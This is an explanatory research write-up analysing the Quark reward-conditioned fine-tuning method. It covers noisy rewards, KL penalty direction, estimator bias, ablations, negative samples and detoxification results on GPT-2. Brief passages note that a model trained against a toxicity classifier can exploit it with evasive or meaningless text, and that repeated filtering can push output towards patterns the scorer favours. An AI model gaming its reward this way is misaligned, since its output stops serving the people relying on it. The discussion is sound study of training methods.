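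Noise does more damage when it affects some texts more than others. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step example with two actions. With the noise parameter set to 0.1, the first action always earns 0.9, while the second earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always picks the second action, because only that action ever earned 1, so the policy earns 0.1 on average.

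Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in a gambling game where one action always gives a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it trains on. They prove that an agent can reliably reach a requested outcome only if the outcome doesn't depend on randomness outside the agent's control. They fix the problem by labelling each recording with the average return of similar behaviour. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised the best score from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the highest possible average.

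These results matter less for Quark than for robots or games. Quark's model chooses every token itself, so only the scorer can add outside randomness, and a classifier with fixed parameters adds none. Lu and colleagues queried the Perspective API from January to May 2022, and an update during those months could have changed a text's score. With a noisy scorer, the equivalent of Paster's remedy would be to score each text several times and sort by the average.

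The number of bins also affects the risk. Russo simulated 99 actions with volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliable action averaging 0.9. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes worked much better than the softer rule. But very high thresholds favoured the volatile actions, and the average reward fell below its starting point. Adding bins raises the threshold for the top one, so a noisy scorer should have fewer bins than an exact one.

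Repeating the loop doesn't always remove the effect of noise. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) used a one-step problem with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its matching goal 60% of the time. The best policy for a goal always takes the matching action, but the trained policy takes it only 60% of the time. Further rounds don't help because the algorithm requests both goals equally often, so each round trains on the same equal mix of actions.

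Quark requests only the top token during exploration, so this counterexample doesn't apply directly. If the algorithm requested one goal every time and learned from only the newest batch, the matching action's share would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 over three rounds, and keep rising towards 1. Small amounts of noise may not cause serious problems in the original setting either. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the learned policies and their values change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random.

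### Hard prompts

Pool-wide bins are a more serious problem for Quark than noise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the requested return occurs in the data for every starting situation, which for Quark means every prompt. If the top bin counts as a reward of 1 and every other bin as 0, their single-step theorem limits the model's failure rate to ε(1/α + 2), where ε is the probability that an outcome departs from its usual value and α is the lowest top-bin share of any prompt. With an exact scorer, ε is zero, so a perfectly trained model always succeeds as long as α is above zero. For a prompt with no top-bin samples, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

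Suppose half of the 85,000 prompts in the toxicity experiment were hostile and half were harmless, with 2% of the hostile prompts' continuations in the top bin and 38% of the harmless prompts'. The first top bin would then contain 850 examples with hostile prompts and 16,150 with harmless ones. The top token would also require a much larger change for hostile prompts. The cut-off distribution would be 3.91 nats from the original for a hostile prompt, because the model would have to write text from its best 2% every time, compared with 0.97 nats for a harmless one.

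The hostile prompts thus need the largest change and supply the fewest examples of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for imperfect learning, which for a single step is √(2L)/α, where L is the model's average error in predicting the data. For the same L, the bound is 19 times as large at α = 0.02 as at α = 0.38. This is the worst case, and a model that generalises well from harmless prompts may do far better. Exploration can help too, since each round samples with the top token on every hostile prompt and adds any successes to the pool.

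Long texts raise a similar difficulty. If a good story needs ten good sentences, and each sentence turns out well half the time, only 1 story in 1,024 is good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, for this reason, return-conditioned learning can need exponentially more data as tasks get longer, even without noise. Quark's bins help because their thresholds are relative. In the first round, the top bin may hold stories with seven or more good sentences, about 17% of the total, and later rounds can build on those. This only works if the reward gives partial credit. If every imperfect story scored 0, nearly all the stories in the first round would have the same score, and there would be almost no way to rank them.

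## What does the KL penalty do?

Quark and PPO-style training both penalise the trained model, p_θ, for departing from the original model, p₀, but they use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Quark's loss contains the forward KL, KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ), which averages log(p₀/p_θ) over the original model's distribution. The PPO-style penalty is based on the reverse KL, KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), which averages log(p_θ/p₀) over the trained model's samples.

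The forward KL is large when the trained model rarely writes something the original model often writes, while the reverse KL is large when the trained model often writes something the original almost never would. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains the usual penalty in the second way.

In the invented example "The driver was", the original model gives "late" a probability of 0.50, "kind" 0.30 and "stupid" 0.20. If the trained model drops "stupid" and raises the other two in proportion, the reverse KL is 0.22 nats and the forward KL is infinite. Suppose instead that the trained model raises a nonsense word from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to one half and lowers the other three in proportion. The reverse KL is then 3.9 nats and the forward KL is 0.69.

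Detoxification with Quark is meant to remove text, which the forward KL penalizes. The reverse KL penalizes this removal much less, and it protects better against strange new text that happens to score well.

### What the model converges to

The effect of Quark's penalty has a simple formula if the model can represent any distribution. The derivation below is an illustration and doesn't appear in Lu and colleagues' paper.

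Take one prefix (the prompt and the text so far) and one reward token r_k. Let q(v) be the share of samples in bin k that continue this prefix with token v. Equation 2 computes both of its terms at the prefixes of the stored samples, so its value at this prefix is

Σ q(v) · log p(v) − β · Σ p₀(v) · log [ p₀(v) / p(v) ] = Σ [ q(v) + β · p₀(v) ] · log p(v) + constant

where p is the trained model's next-token distribution and the constant doesn't depend on p. A weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. The weights here add up to 1 + β, so the optimum is

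p(v) = [ q(v) + β · p₀(v) ] / (1 + β)

This is a mixture of the bin's distribution and the original model's. The original model gets about 4.8% of the weight at β = 0.05, 1% at 0.01 (the repetition task's value), and 23% at 0.3 (the highest value in Lu and colleagues' search).

Suppose that in the top bin, "late" follows the prompt 90% of the time, "kind" 10% and "stupid" never. The mixture still gives "stupid" a probability of 0.010 at β = 0.05 and 0.046 at β = 0.3. A token's probability can't fall below β/(1 + β) of its original value, or 1/21 at β = 0.05, so a model trained with the penalty can't reproduce the top bin's cut-off exactly.

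A small weight at each token adds up over a text. At β = 0.05, about 62% of twenty-token continuations would contain at least one token drawn from the original model's share, though most of these tokens would be harmless. The sampling method also matters. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which Lu and colleagues used to evaluate toxicity, would never pick "stupid" in this example, because the probabilities of "late" and "kind" add up to more than 0.9 at either value of β.

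Maximising reward under a reverse KL penalty leads to a different optimum, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give as

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also derive the optimum for maximising reward under a forward KL penalty, which is β · p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), with the constant Λ chosen for the same purpose. To compare the three, suppose the scorer gives "late" 0.9, "kind" 0.8 and "stupid" 0.1:

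| Objective | β | late | kind | stupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Quark (likelihood, forward KL) | 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Quark (likelihood, forward KL) | 0.3 | 0.808 | 0.146 | 0.046 |
| Reward, reverse KL | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.00000004 |
| Reward, reverse KL | 0.3 | 0.686 | 0.295 | 0.019 |
| Reward, forward KL | 0.05 | 0.871 | 0.117 | 0.012 |
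| Reward, forward KL | 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.276 | 0.059 |

With the reverse KL, a bad word's probability shrinks exponentially as its reward falls, so it can fall almost to zero. Both forward-KL objectives leave it around 1% at β = 0.05.

The coefficient β also has a different meaning in Quark. In the reward-based objectives, β weights the KL penalty relative to the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In Quark, β weights the penalty relative to the log-likelihood, and the scale of the scores doesn't matter because Quark sorts samples by rank.

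A weakness of Quark's mixture is that the original model's weight stays the same however strange the bin's text is. If high-scoring nonsense filled the top bin, the formula would still give that nonsense at least 95% of the probability. Under the reverse-KL formula, with β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, a higher reward can multiply the odds of one text against another by at most e²⁰, about 485 million, so a nonsense string that was originally a trillion times less likely than an ordinary reply would still be less likely than that reply.

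These results assume the KL direction in Equation 2, but the code printed in the paper computes the reverse KL. With Quark's likelihood term and a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.05, the probabilities of "late" and "kind" would stay at 0.892 and 0.108, but the probability of "stupid" would fall below one in a billion.

### The penalty in Quark's experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the penalty on the toxicity task by removing it and by replacing the exact divergence with a pointwise estimate. This estimate uses only the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a single token.

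They scored 25 continuations per prompt. Average maximum toxicity is the worst score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, supplied the perplexity, where lower values suggest more fluent text. The results on the validation prompts were:

| KL term | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
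|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Pointwise estimate | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the exact penalty trades a little reward for better language, while the pointwise estimate makes both worse. They suspect noise in the estimate is the cause. The differences are too small to establish these effects with the few random seeds they ran, which weren't enough to form stable confidence intervals. With their test set of 10,000 prompts, the difference between two independent toxicity probabilities of about 0.03 has a standard error of roughly 0.0025. The difference between using no penalty and using the exact one is 0.004, and retraining with another seed could add more variation.

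There is another reason for doubt about the pointwise result. If the pointwise term went directly into the loss on stored tokens, the objective would become

log p_θ(y) − β · log [ p₀(y) / p_θ(y) ] = (1 + β) · log p_θ(y) − β · log p₀(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the trained model, so the penalty would only multiply the likelihood term by 1.05, or by 0.95 if the ratio inside the log were inverted. The Adam optimiser largely cancels a constant factor like this because it scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The pointwise run should then have matched the run with no penalty, but their perplexities differ by 0.57. The gap between the run with no penalty and the run with the exact penalty is the same size, and run-to-run noise could explain both. However, Lu and colleagues don't say where they put the estimate, and adding it to the reward would have a different effect.

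The exact divergence contains information that a stored token can't provide. Under the first section's "mild change" (0.60, 0.35 and 0.05), the log-ratio log(p₀/p_θ) is −0.18 for "late", −0.15 for "kind" and 1.39 for "stupid". The top bin contains only the first two words, so the pointwise penalty there is always slightly negative and doesn't reflect that "stupid" has lost most of its probability. The exact forward KL is 0.14 whichever word the sample contains.

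Lu and colleagues also varied β. Raising it lowered perplexity but also lowered the reward and slightly increased toxicity. The mixture formula predicts this, since a larger β gives the original model more weight. A trend across several values is somewhat better evidence than a comparison of two single runs. Comparing no penalty with the exact penalty shows the same pattern.

The penalty seems to make a modest difference in these results. The original GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 0.520 on the test prompts, so all three versions removed most of the toxicity. The version without a penalty didn't degenerate into nonsense. Its word variety scores matched those of the version with the exact penalty, at 0.79 for two-word sequences and 0.83 for three-word sequences.

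### Errors in sampled estimates

Most later systems estimate KL from sampled tokens, and how they estimate it can change what the penalty does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared two common estimators of the reverse KL. For a sampled token, K1 is log(p_θ/p₀) and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is p₀/p_θ. Both give the right value on average when the samples come from the trained model.

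A correct value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, however. When K1 is a term in the loss, its average gradient is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some must lower others. For K3, the ratio in the gradient converts an average over the trained model's choices into an average over the original's:

−Σ p_θ(v) · [ p₀(v) / p_θ(v) ] · ∇log p_θ(v) = −Σ p₀(v) · ∇log p_θ(v)

The right-hand side is the gradient of the forward KL at that token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same result. Putting K3 in the loss is popular with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a variant of PPO that has no value network and compares several answers to the same prompt. Many people who meant to penalise reverse KL have therefore been applying a noisy version of Quark's forward penalty.

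Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two mid-sized language models, on mathematics problems with each estimator in each position:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

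Putting the K1 estimator in the reward produced the best models. At β = 0.05, Qwen models trained this way did better than those trained with K3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. This is only weak evidence against Quark's KL direction, because K3 is subject to sampling noise that Quark's exact sum avoids.

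*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with K3 in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

K2, half the squared log-ratio, has the correct reverse-KL gradient on fresh samples, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that it becomes biased on samples from an earlier policy. Quark trains mostly on such samples, but it sums over the vocabulary, which gives the exact next-token divergence at any prefix, regardless of which model generated the text.

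The KL is exact only for single tokens. The forward KL between whole texts would require prefixes written by the original model, but the trained model writes most of the pool after the first few rounds. Computing it exactly would also require summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many.

### Direction and diversity

Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because minimising it can concentrate a model on one kind of output, and forward KL as "mass-covering", because minimising it spreads the model over everything in the target. On that view, Quark's forward KL penalty should preserve more variety than PPO's reverse KL penalty.

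GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't apply well to reward training. The intuition comes from fitting a target with a model that is too simple, such as a single bell curve for data with two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target with either direction of KL, so the shape of the target matters more. That shape depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the original probabilities. At β = 0.001 with reverse KL, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Equally rewarded answers keep their original odds at any β, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common correct one.

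In one of the simulations, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the common output to the rarer one when β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Either direction of KL could produce varied or narrow output, depending on β.

Quark differs from both of these objectives because it has a likelihood term. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret training on filtered samples as minimising the forward KL from the filtered distribution to the model. Quark adds a second forward KL, from the original model, and the two combine into a single forward KL from the mixture derived above. If a bin contains many kinds of good text, the model therefore has a varied target even when β is zero.

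*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the goal of maximising average reward causes the loss of variety, and that the KL term only opposes this goal. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, after which the KL term only interpolates between the new target and the original model. Quark's penalty similarly interpolates within each round, but repeated selection can still narrow the output over many rounds.

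*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for forward KL. In its experiments, models trained on mathematics with reverse KL, or with no KL term, became better at solving problems in one attempt but worse when allowed many attempts. They also solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Models trained with forward KL did better than those trained with standard GRPO, both in one attempt and in many.

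Li and colleagues describe the forward KL as rehearsal because it keeps training the model on what the original would have written. In the mixture formula, Quark's penalty acts like extra training data from the original model, which supports that description. But Li and colleagues' method also removes the penalty on problems the original model handles badly, so the direction of the KL may not account for the whole improvement.

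That second change could be useful for Quark because, on a hostile prompt, the KL penalty encourages the model to keep some of the original model's toxic replies. Training could use a lower β for prompts whose first samples scored badly, although Lu and colleagues use the same value throughout.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts the size of this damage. The paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, the model forgot less with reinforcement learning.

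To study the cause, they trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of how much the parameters changed. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

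Quark therefore penalises the best predictor of forgetting in that study. A good predictor isn't necessarily a cause, but one experiment supports a causal link. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

They also prove that, of all distributions that always succeed, the one produced by keeping only the successful samples is closest to the original in reverse KL. In Quark's first round, the top bin is such a selection, so even without a penalty, its target is as close to the original as any distribution that always lands in that bin can be. Later rounds raise the threshold and move the target further away.

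Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study online, off-policy methods such as Quark. Quark's KL ablation measured toxicity, fluency and word variety, so it doesn't show whether the penalty protected other abilities.

### Training without the penalty

Several recent recipes omit the KL term. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to zero in its configuration for GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs and still saw little forgetting on standard benchmarks. This can be consistent with Li and colleagues' 85% figure because they counted individual problems, and a model can keep its average score while it stops solving some problems and starts solving others.

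Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher scores in ordinary training. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the samples come from an older copy of the model. Runs without a penalty became unstable there, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable, even with a β of 0.005.

Quark reuses much older samples, yet its run without a KL penalty worked about as well as the others, probably because its training target stays fixed between explorations.

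The type of reward also limits how far the newer recipes apply to Quark. Shah and colleagues' rewards come from programs that check an answer, so odd phrasing can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. A toxicity classifier can give a high score to text that is merely evasive or meaningless. Dropping the penalty with a scorer like that is riskier than the results on mathematics suggest.

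## Why train on low-scoring samples, and which other choices matter?

After training, users of a Quark model only ever ask for the top token, so training on the other four bins looks wasteful. Lu and colleagues tried leaving those bins out. They also changed where new samples come from and, in one run, removed the reward tokens. The table gives the results on the toxicity validation prompts. Distinct bigrams, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text, measure variety:

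| Source of new samples | Bins used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, top token (standard Quark) | All | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Trained model, top token | Top only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Trained model, random tokens | All | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
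| Trained model, no tokens | Top only | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

These runs cover one task, toxicity, and one model size, GPT-2 large. In the checklist that accompanies the paper, Lu and colleagues mention ablations "across many domains", but their ablation section includes no other tasks. As in the KL ablation, they ran too few random seeds to rule out chance, but the gaps between runs are much larger here.

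### Keeping only the top bin

Training on the top bin alone gives the lowest toxicity in the table but by far the worst text. Perplexity rises by 72% and distinct bigrams fall by almost half. Repetition usually lowers perplexity because it makes text easier to predict, so the rise suggests that the text became odd as well as repetitive.

The idealised theory doesn't predict this result. In the mixture formula from the previous section, the target for the top token depends only on the top bin and the original model, so removing the lower bins shouldn't change it. The explanation must involve limited data, limited training, or the parameters that all the tokens share.

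Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the sequences in the top bin. This is plausible because if all 64,000 training draws in the first round come from the 17,000 samples in that bin, the model sees each sample 3.8 times on average, compared with 0.75 times in standard Quark.

But the same change also gives the top token five times as many training examples, about 1.02 million instead of 205,000 over the full run. More training on the same target could by itself lower toxicity and move the model further from the original. The loop can then amplify any loss of variety, because the model's less varied output goes back into the pool and supplies the next top bin.

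Lu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They could have measured the loss on held-out top-bin samples, since overfitting would make it rise while the training loss fell. They could also have trained for a fifth as many steps, to match the number of top-token examples in standard Quark. A stronger KL penalty might also have preserved some fluency, so the result doesn't rule out a usable version of top-bin training.

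### Exploring without the top token

Sampling new text with random reward tokens raises average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.286. Lu and colleagues explain that uniform exploration makes finding better samples less likely. The equal-sized bins also provide a more exact reason. If the model had learned every bin perfectly and all prompts were alike, picking tokens at random would reproduce the existing pool. A fifth of the new samples would fall in each bin, the thresholds would stay the same, and the top token would never represent better text than before.

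Exploring with the original model should stall in the same way, since every batch then has the original distribution. The two runs do have nearly equal average maximum toxicity, at 0.286 and 0.291. Their toxicity probabilities differ more, at 0.109 and 0.183, which may be due to differences between prompts. With random tokens, a hostile prompt gets the top token a fifth of the time, even if only 2% of its earlier continuations reached the top bin, so its new samples should be less toxic than its old ones.

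The run that explores with the original model also separates the effect of conditioning from that of repeating the loop. Before training, GPT-2 has an average maximum toxicity of 0.527. Training it to write like the best fifth of its own samples lowers this to 0.291, and letting the sample pool improve lowers it further to 0.194. The first step accounts for about 70% of the total reduction, both on this measure and on toxicity probability. The figure for untrained GPT-2 comes from the test prompts, but standard Quark scores almost the same on both sets.

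### Removing the tokens

Training on the top bin without reward tokens is ordinary fine-tuning on the best samples. It does worse than standard Quark on every measure in the table. Lu and colleagues conclude that the tokens are useful for both exploration and training.

The two top-bin runs complicate that conclusion. When every training example starts with the same token, the token carries no information, so the run with it should behave much like the run without it. But average maximum toxicity is 0.115 and perplexity is 21.92 with the token, compared with 0.263 and 14.19 without it. Lu and colleagues don't discuss the gap. Either the two runs differed in some other way, or results vary a lot from run to run, or a constant token affects training for a reason the theory doesn't cover. Until someone repeats these runs, they are weak evidence about what happens when a loop keeps only its best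 samples.

### How many bins, and how often to explore

Lu and colleagues found that more bins lowered toxicity and slightly worsened the language. A narrower top bin has a higher average reward, but it also contains fewer examples. For the first round of the toxicity experiment, and with the uniform rewards of the earlier illustration, the trade-off is:

| Number of bins | Samples in the top bin | Mean reward of the top bin | Top-token examples in a batch of 128 |
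|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,500 | 0.75 | 64 |
| 5 | 17,000 | 0.90 | about 26 |
| 10 | 8,500 | 0.95 | about 13 |

Going from two bins to five raises the mean reward by 0.15, while going from five to ten adds only 0.05 and halves the number of examples in each bin. This may be why Lu and colleagues chose five, although they tried up to ten and toxicity kept falling as they added bins.

They also varied the number of explorations per 8,000 training steps. More frequent exploration gave lower toxicity and more varied text, while perplexity first fell and then rose. They suggest that a larger pool of samples reduces overfitting at first, but that pursuing reward later makes the text somewhat less fluent.

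This comparison fixes the number of training steps but not the amount of generated text. If each round adds one continuation per prompt, a one-round run has 85,000 samples and trains on each about 12 times. A 16-round run must generate and score 16 times as many samples, and trains on each 0.75 times on average. Its advantage could come from having more samples or from having samples generated by a better model. The run that explored with the original model suggests that sampling from a better model matters a lot. Assuming it used the usual 16 rounds, it had just as many samples as standard Quark, yet its toxicity probability was five times as high.

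### Tagging and filtering

Many later methods filter their samples instead of tagging them. They generate several answers to each prompt, discard those that score badly, fine-tune on the rest, and often repeat the process. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) and ReST (Gulcehre et al., 2023) in this family. RAFT (Reward rAnked Fine-Tuning) works the same way.

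Filtering is simple and stable, and it needs no special token at test time. Its main drawback is that it discards text. A difficult problem may yield few good samples or none, so the model learns little from the problems where it most needs to improve. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a fixed number of attempts per prompt therefore biases the training data towards easy prompts. With eight attempts each, a prompt with a 75% success rate yields six examples on average, and a prompt with a 5% success rate yields 0.4.

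Quark's top bin also underrepresents hostile prompts, but Quark still trains on them under lower reward tokens. This gives the model continued training on those prompts but doesn't directly show it good replies to them.

Filtering can also narrow the output. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that repeated fine-tuning on top outputs can concentrate a model on patterns the scorer favours, even unnatural ones, and calls this the most important problem with the method. Quark's top-bin run had high perplexity and low variety, which is consistent with this problem.

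Tagging text with its score also works outside Quark's loop. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) argues for keeping unwanted text in the training data and uses conditional training, which teaches the model to predict text given its preference score. Using the scores from the start of pretraining reduced toxicity much more than adding them in a later fine-tuning stage of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Quark can only add them later, because it starts from a pretrained model.

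### How a bad sample can teach good behaviour

Quark makes a bad sample more probable after a low-reward token. Most other methods that use bad samples make them less probable, which is hard to do without destabilizing training. The ordinary loss on a good sample, −log p, can't fall below zero. Reversing its sign for a bad sample gives log p, which has no lower limit. It is −2.3 when the sample has a probability of 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it keeps falling as training makes the sample less probable. *RIFT* (2026), which weights samples by reward instead of filtering them, reports that simply multiplying reward and log-probability leads to severe training collapse. Quark avoids this problem by using the ordinary loss for every bin.

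*NFT* (2025) takes another route, using the fact that the good and bad samples together make up everything the model writes. If a is the share of good samples, then

p(y) = a · p⁺(y) + (1 − a) · p⁻(y)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of good and bad samples. Knowing p and p⁻ is therefore enough to work out p⁺. In the earlier example with the prompt "The driver was", "stupid" has a probability of 0.20 overall and 0.24625 among the four lower bins. With a = 0.2, its probability in the top bin must be (0.20 − 0.8 · 0.24625)/0.2 = 0.015. *NFT* builds this relation into the model's loss, so that fitting the wrong answers also trains the distribution of right ones.

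Quark has no such constraint. Its predictions after r_1 and after r_5 affect each other only through shared parameters, so the lower bins can help the top token only indirectly. They might keep the model fluent on a wide range of text or make the difference between tokens clearer. Lu and colleagues didn't try intermediate versions, such as training on the top two bins or dropping only the worst one, which could have shown which samples help.

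Bad samples can contain useful material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 responses with wrong final answers, using the ordinary loss. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, but was 5–10% worse across benchmarks than a model trained on the same number of correct responses. This method is closer to Quark than most of the recent work is, because training raised the probability of the bad samples. However, Quark's low bins contain only the model's own text, whereas these responses came from a dataset built with R1, a strong reasoning model, so the Qwen model could learn from better reasoning than its own.

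### Recent evidence on negative samples

The clearest evidence for training on negative samples concerns the variety of a model's answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics, either by rewarding only correct answers or by penalising only incorrect ones. Rewarding correct answers improved the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but reduced the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Penalising incorrect answers improved on the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched PPO or GRPO. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give, whereas rewarding one correct answer takes probability from all the others.

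*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same contrast in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Training on positive samples alone quickly lowered entropy and shortened responses. Negative samples kept entropy higher and helped the model generalise. But training on either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning.

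The kind of negative sample also matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that an extra negative example improved accuracy up to ten times as much as an extra positive one during a critical phase of training, and that plausible wrong answers helped much more than obvious ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write plausible wrong answers and reports gains with three models on seven benchmarks. It also found that careless use of negative samples often gave worse results than reinforcement learning without them. If this carries over to Quark, the bin just below the top may be more useful than the bin of crude insults.

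Other results favour good samples. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, came surprisingly close to more complex reinforcement learning. An improved version, RAFT++, learned faster than GRPO at first and then slowed down. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), better selection among correct answers produced most of the improvement, while better selection among incorrect ones mainly affected efficiency and stability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that either kind of sample worked where the model was already strong, but positive samples consistently worked better on logic puzzles where it was weak. When training makes a wrong answer less likely, a weak model has few good alternatives that can become more likely instead.

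GPT-2 can already write harmless sentences, so detoxification resembles the cases in which the model is already good at the task. That favours keeping the low-scoring samples, but only by analogy, because nearly all of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks and from methods that train the model to make bad samples less likely.

Keeping bad samples can also teach the model text it shouldn't produce. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a small model so that it saw certain passwords only in examples that discouraged it from writing them. The model still guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. The risk is more direct with Quark's lower bins, since training explicitly makes their text more likely after a low reward token. Anyone who starts the pool from an outside dataset should therefore remove passwords and other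 secrets before training, because a low score won't keep the model from learning them.

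## How well does it reduce toxicity and steer sentiment?

The ablations compared versions of Quark with one another. To compare Quark with other methods, Lu and colleagues tested it on two standard tasks of the time: making GPT-2 large less toxic and steering its writing towards positive or negative sentiment.

### The toxicity test

The prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), in which Gehman and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings to measure how often pretrained language models produce toxic text. One of them is "I cant believe the people of", which is harmless in itself but could easily lead to an insult. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 of the prompts and tested on the same 10,000 that Liu and colleagues had used in 2021 to evaluate DExperts, an earlier detoxification method. All 10,000 test prompts are non-toxic, so the test measures how often a model becomes offensive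 without provocation, not how it responds to abuse.

Each prompt has 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Higher numbers in the results mean more toxicity, which is the reverse of the reward's scale.

Average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations, so they make GPT-2, the original model, look more toxic than its typical output. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2 would reach its toxicity probability of 0.520 with only 2.9% of its continuations being toxic, because 1 − 0.971²⁵ is 0.52. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some prompts are riskier than others.

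Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO and four other methods. PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal state while it writes. GeDi and DExperts change the next-word probabilities with the help of additional language models. DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. A second set of prompts came from WritingPrompts, a dataset for story writing that none of the methods had trained on:

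| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.590 | 36.20 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.363 | 38.11 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.050 | 91.16 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
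| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

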